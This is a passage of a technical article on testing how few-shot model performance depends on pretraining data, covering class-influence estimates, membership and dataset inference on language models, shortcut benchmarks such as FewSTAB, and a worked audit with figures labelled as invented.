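For cat and dog breeds, choosing classes by name worked almost as well as training thousands of networks. On CIFAR-10 and cars, it seriously hurt performance, probably because it removed too much useful data. Removing harmful classes gained more than 2 points on only three of the 11 targets. The gains reported are the best across different numbers of removed classes, so they may be slightly overstated. The flower dataset, the only target with as few as 20 training images per class, showed no gain.

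The main source of error is noise, because even thousands of networks give only a rough estimate of each of the 1,000 classes' influence. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* checked for this by adding 1,000 dummy classes that could have no effect and counting how many ranked among the 100 classes with the highest estimated influence. The share of dummy classes in that top 100 was generally still falling at 6,000 networks, so more networks would have improved the estimates.

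Estimates for individual images are even less reliable. Jain and colleagues examined 26 cases in which a class seemed especially harmful to a particular image. When they retrained without the class, the image was classified correctly more often in 61.5% of cases and less often in 34.6%. Removing a class also removes useful training images, and that loss can outweigh the benefit. The estimates also depend on the target dataset. Estimates made for CIFAR-10 worked better than random choices on other datasets, but not as well as estimates made for those datasets.

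With 71,828 networks, Jain and colleagues could also estimate the influence of single training images. The most helpful images were often copies of test images, so the method can detect leaked test images and measure their effect.

### Choosing a test

The four tests differ greatly in cost and in what they can establish.

| Test | Main cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset classification | Training one small classifier | The datasets differ |
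| Duplicate search | Computing and comparing vectors for all images | The model was exposed to test items |
| Removal by similarity or domain | At least one new pretraining run for each removed set | The removed data caused part of the score |
| Influence of classes | Hundreds or thousands of pretraining runs | The average effect of each class |

A duplicate search is a sensible first step because it takes fairly little effort and can reveal a clearly compromised test. If the result matters, removing the suspected data and retraining is more informative. This comes closest to the definition of dataset specificity, since only the pretraining dataset changes. But removing data also makes the dataset smaller, so a fair comparison needs a second model trained on an equally large dataset that still contains the suspected kind of data. The choice of what to remove matters just as much, as the two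 CLIP experiments show.

Influence estimates are most useful when nobody knows which data to suspect. Each of Jain and colleagues' networks took about half an hour to train on one GPU, and the whole process took just under 20 days on eight GPUs. They report that using 1,000 networks, which takes about two and a half days, still gave meaningful results, and the same pretrained networks can be reused for any number of targets.

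This quickly becomes impractical for larger models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed several days on eight GPUs to train a single CLIP model. At three days each, training 7,540 such models would take about 62 years on the same machine. Researchers studying a model of that size would have to test a few large groups of data, such as one website or one style of image, and would not learn which items within a group affected performance.

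## How can the dependence be detected when the pretraining data are closed?

Outsiders can test a closed model for shortcuts and measure how much the labelled examples help it, but they can seldom find out which pretraining data it depends on. In a controlled comparison from June 2026, methods for guessing whether a language model had trained on a given text did no better than chance. Tests for training on a whole dataset did somewhat better, with 201 correct results out of 335.

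The methods researchers can use depend largely on what the developer releases. Llama and Qwen's developers publish the models' weights but not the training data, so researchers can examine the models' internals. Other companies offer only an online service, where researchers can see the model's answers and sometimes the probabilities of the words in them.

### Did the model train on this text?

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method measures the loss, which is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so a very low loss on a text suggests that it was among them. But the loss can also be low on a text outside the training data if that text consists of common phrases, as a routine business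 letter does.

Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, try to correct for this with the following score:

score = average of (ℓ − 0.5h)

Here ℓ is the loss for one token, and h is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. A low score suggests that the model trained on the text. Because the score includes h, predicting the right token where many were plausible is stronger evidence of training than predicting the last word of a stock phrase.

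The score had an AUC of 0.70 on Wikipedia articles and 0.63 on Stack Exchange posts, averaged over five models with 2.7 to 20 billion weights. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen Wikipedia articles, it correctly flagged 22% of the seen ones.

Even these modest results may be inflated. The "seen" Wikipedia articles date from before 2017 and the "unseen" ones from 2023 or later, so the two sets differ in topics and vocabulary. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that caught 94.7% of the older articles at the same rate of false alarms just by counting words, without using a language model.

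Dates are only one source of error. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that researchers may collect the unseen texts slightly differently, and that unusual texts may be easy to tell apart even if the seen and unseen texts are alike on average. The same problem affects recorded speech. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026), an attack had an AUC of 0.938 on one dataset, but a classifier that used only the sound of the recordings reached 0.998.

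One control is to repeat the attack on a model that certainly was not trained on the suspected data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for tabular models. If an attack is right 75% of the time on the suspected model and 70% on the control, only the extra 5 points are evidence that the suspected model was trained on the data.

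Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for open models, using copies of Pythia models saved partway through training. The training texts came in random order, so the texts used before the save differed only by chance from those used after it. Classifiers given only the text could not distinguish the two groups, which confirmed that the comparison was fair. Six membership inference methods had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none was significantly above 0.5.

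### Why the signal is so weak

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that these attacks performed close to chance on Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights, except on computer code. They give two main reasons. First, developers train on an enormous number of texts and use most of them only about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Second, unseen texts share many phrases with the training data. In Wikipedia articles held out from training, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

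A much stronger attack did only moderately better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. Each text was in the training data of some of these models but not others. The attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the typical losses of the two groups. If the models that trained on the text have losses near 2.8 and the others near 3.0, a loss of 2.82 suggests that the target model trained on it too.

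Attacks that each used 128 reference models had an AUC below 0.7 on models trained for one pass over a typical amount of data, and only 0.55 on the largest. But when a model with 140 million weights was trained on its data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the last. Popular test questions, which many websites copy, may therefore be easier to detect than an average web page.

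Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts with the strongest signs of having been in the training data. Of these, 713 had been, but the model would have needed about 230,000 attempts to reproduce even the easiest one. So the partial-prompt test, which revealed that Qwen had memorised mathematics problems, can miss texts that a model trained on.

### Testing a whole dataset

Weak evidence that a model was trained on individual texts can add up over a dataset. A method called LLM Dataset Inference calculates several membership scores for each item in a suspected dataset and in a reference set that the model was not trained on. It then checks whether the scores indicate, on average, that the suspected items are more likely than the reference items to have been in the training data.

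Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this and two other methods on 25 models. Only 60% of the results were correct, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Dataset inference did best, with 28 of 32 results correct on samples of 2,000 documents from the Pile. But it can give a false positive if the reference set differs from the suspected one in style or subject. For a public benchmark, an outsider may have no matching set that was certainly absent from the model's training data.

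Another of the three methods, CoDeC, needs no reference set. It puts one item from a dataset in front of another and checks whether this improves the model's predictions. If it usually doesn't, the model has probably already learned the dataset. CoDeC flagged all of the same 32 cases, including the 16 samples that the models had not trained on. This is a serious fault for finding leaked test items, but it matters less for checking the claim that a model learned a task from a few examples, because training on either part of a dataset exposes the model to the task.

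Even a perfect detector would establish only that the model had seen the data, not that this had raised its score. OpenAI, for example, found that thousands of duplicate images barely affected CLIP's accuracy.

### Few-shot tasks with a planted shortcut

Other tests check how a model behaves when a shortcut stops working, which requires no access to its training data. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, developed such a test, called FewSTAB. It builds tasks from existing collections of labelled images:

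1. A captioning model describes every image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives as attributes, such as "water" or "green".
2. The program draws five classes at random and gives each a different attribute that only some of its images have.
3. For the support set, it picks images that have their own class's attribute and none of the other four. All the lions might be near water, for example.
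4. For the query set, it looks for images without their own class's attribute but with one from another class, such as a lion on green grass when "green" belongs to the vases. It prefers images with few other common attributes, so that the model has fewer alternative shortcuts.

A classifier that has learned "water means lion" will then make mistakes. FewSTAB records the accuracy of the worst class in each task and averages it over 3,000 tasks. The table compares these averages with those for randomly drawn tasks, for three of the ten methods Zheng and colleagues tested. All tasks had five classes, with five labelled examples per class.

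| Method | miniImageNet: random / FewSTAB | tieredImageNet: random / FewSTAB | Birds: random / FewSTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 52.0% / 32.1% | 62.5% / 31.0% | 75.7% / 60.1% |
| RFS | 55.7% / 36.9% | 62.7% / 31.2% | 74.3% / 55.0% |
| BOIL | 15.2% / 13.1% | 18.6% / 14.9% | 21.3% / 19.2% |

The first two methods lost about half their worst-class accuracy on tieredImageNet. BOIL lost little, but only because it also did badly on the random tasks, so a small drop does not by itself show robustness.

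The comparison with random tasks is essential, because the worst of five classes tends to have low measured accuracy even without a shortcut. If a classifier's true accuracy were 60% on every class, the worst class would average about 45% from sampling noise alone with 15 queries per class, as in these tests.

Some of the drop may also come from harder images, since a lion with a person or a vase in the picture may be harder to recognise whatever the support set contains. When Zheng and colleagues only required that queries lack their own class's attribute, the average drop on miniImageNet was 5.1 points. Adding misleading attributes from other classes raised it to 13.3 points, and the last selection step raised it to 15.1. Testing the same queries with a support set that lacks the shortcut would separate the effect of harder images from that of the shortcut.

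The ten methods ranked almost the same on random and FewSTAB tasks, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00, so FewSTAB mainly adds a measure of how much each method's performance drops. Because FewSTAB plants its shortcut in the support set, it can't show that pretraining caused the drop. Running the same tasks on models with different pretraining data would show whether the shortcut hurts some models' performance more than others'.

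### Shortcuts in text

In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) looked for shortcuts in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned the models on small parts of standard datasets and estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction.

Training on nine film reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 49.7% to 60.3%. But the words most associated with its negative predictions were common and uninformative, and included stop words (words like "the" and "of"). "Bad" and "good" became prominent only with about ten times as many reviews. The method used to rank the words gives extra weight to frequent ones, which may exaggerate the role of stop words, although it did pick out meaningful words when there were more reviews.

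Chen and colleagues also found signs that the models judged whether one sentence follows from another by how many words the two share. After fine-tuning on 0.1% of one dataset for this task, roughly 550 examples, BERT scored 69.1% on that dataset's test set. It scored 38.3% on a second dataset for the same task with other kinds of text, where guessing gives about 33%. An outsider can run this check on any model because it requires only test items from a second source.

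### Searching a frozen image model

If the weights are available, researchers can look for a shortcut without knowing in advance what it might be. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) need only test images with ordinary class labels. They cut patches from the images that a classifier assigns to one class, and split the network's activations on these patches into about ten recurring components, called concepts. One concept might respond to feathers and another to bamboo.

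For each misclassified image, they calculate the change in activations that would best correct the error. Suppose the classifier mistakes a waterbird in a forest for a landbird. If the correction removes the bamboo concept, bamboo probably contributed to the mistake. The score for a concept is

S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

E_FN measures how consistently the correction adds the concept to images that the model wrongly left out of the class. E_FP measures how consistently it removes the concept from images that the model wrongly put in the class. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a likely shortcut if S is above 0.55.

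They then removed the suspected concepts from the activations, without changing any weights. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy for the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing the same number of concepts at random gave 43.7% and 45.4%, so the method had evidently found concepts that affected accuracy.

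It worked less well on coloured digits, where worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, perhaps because the network's concepts mixed colour with shape. On CelebA, the concepts seemed to capture features such as hair length rather than gender. Methods that retrain the model using labels for the shortcut reach 87–93% on Waterbirds, though with a larger network.

The search needs misclassified images, so it may miss a shortcut that also works throughout the test set. The shortcuts in these experiments came from the target datasets. The method could probably find one left over from pretraining, but it would not reveal where the shortcut came from. (Overlay tests, such as laying a fence pattern over the images, need no access to the weights, but they do need a control network.)

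### Tests written after training

The release-date comparison relies on questions too new for a model to have memorised. Researchers can also make such questions by changing the names and numbers in an old test. If a model scores lower on the new version, it had probably memorised some of the original answers.

Suppose the original question is "12 pens cost £9. How much do 20 pens cost?", and the new one is "8 eggs cost £2. How much do 28 eggs cost?" A model that has only memorised "£15" will get the new question wrong. But a model that was trained on thousands of proportion problems will answer both correctly, so a correct answer to the new question doesn't show that the model learned the method from the few examples in the prompt.

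A text with new wording can still repeat content from the training data, and membership inference methods can miss this. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in training texts, the methods confidently classified the results as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. A lightly edited copy of an old question could be misclassified in the same way.

To find out what the examples contribute, a tester can also run the task with no examples, as researchers did with CLIP, and with examples whose labels are shuffled. If shuffled labels work as well as correct ones, the examples probably just helped the model recognise a familiar task. The most informative tasks use an invented rule or notation, although the rule may still combine familiar elements, as in the ARC puzzles.

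### A worked audit

In this example with invented figures, a developer wants to know how much an image model's 5-way 5-shot accuracy depends on its pretraining data. The developer trains the same network without pretraining, with in-domain pretraining on other classes of the target dataset, and with pretraining on each of seven outside datasets.

| Pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
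| In-domain | 70% |
| Outside sources, average | 58% |
| Worst and best outside source | 45% and 66% |

Pretraining raises accuracy from 30% to 70%, a total gain of 40 points. This supports the practical claim that the pretrained model does the task well from a few examples, at least when in-domain data are available. With the 25 labelled images alone, the network scores only 10 points above the 20% expected from guessing.

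The in-domain advantage is 70 − 58 = 12 points, so a developer who reported only the 70% would overstate how well the model learns classes from an unfamiliar domain. But the outside sources provide an average of 28 of the 40 points, so much of what the network learns carries over.

The spread across the seven outside sources is 66 − 45 = 21 points, which is their dataset specificity. For an unusual target with no closely related data, 45% is a safer expectation than 58%. Someone who can choose the best source loses only 4 points compared with in-domain pretraining.

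These figures don't establish whether the model learned the classes from the support set. Its 58% accuracy on the outside sources is well above chance, and it can learn which label belongs to which class only from the labelled images. But it may have learned backgrounds instead of objects, so the developer should also run FewSTAB tasks.

How many tasks does such an audit need? If accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of s points, the number needed to detect a difference of d points between two models is roughly

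N ≈ 16 (s / d)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, if each model gets its own random tasks. Zheng and colleagues used 3,000 tasks and got margins of error of about 0.2 to 0.9 points, which implies that s was between 6 and 25. At the cautious value of 25, the developer needs about 70 tasks to detect the 12-point advantage, 625 to detect the 4-point difference between in-domain pretraining and the best outside source, and 10,000 to detect a one-point difference. Giving every model the same tasks usually reduces these numbers, because a hard task lowers all the scores.

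Running more tasks can't make up for having few sources. If the seven outside scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, the margin of error for their average is about 6 points, however many tasks the developer runs. With other sources, the in-domain advantage might have been 6 points or 18 points.

An outsider can't produce any row of this table for a closed model, because each one requires a new pretraining run under known conditions. The outsider can change the target task and the number of examples, but not the pretraining dataset. A closed model's score of 70% could be an in-domain or out-of-domain result. Removing suspected data and training reference models are impossible for the same reason, and the search for shortcut concepts also requires the weights.

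Comparing published models gives only partial evidence of the dependence, since they usually differ in training method as well as data. Which model does best also depends on the target dataset. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) found that no pretrained model was consistently the most robust when labels were limited. CLIP did well on variants of ImageNet, but a model pretrained on ImageNet without labels beat it on photographs from unfamiliar wildlife cameras and tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals.
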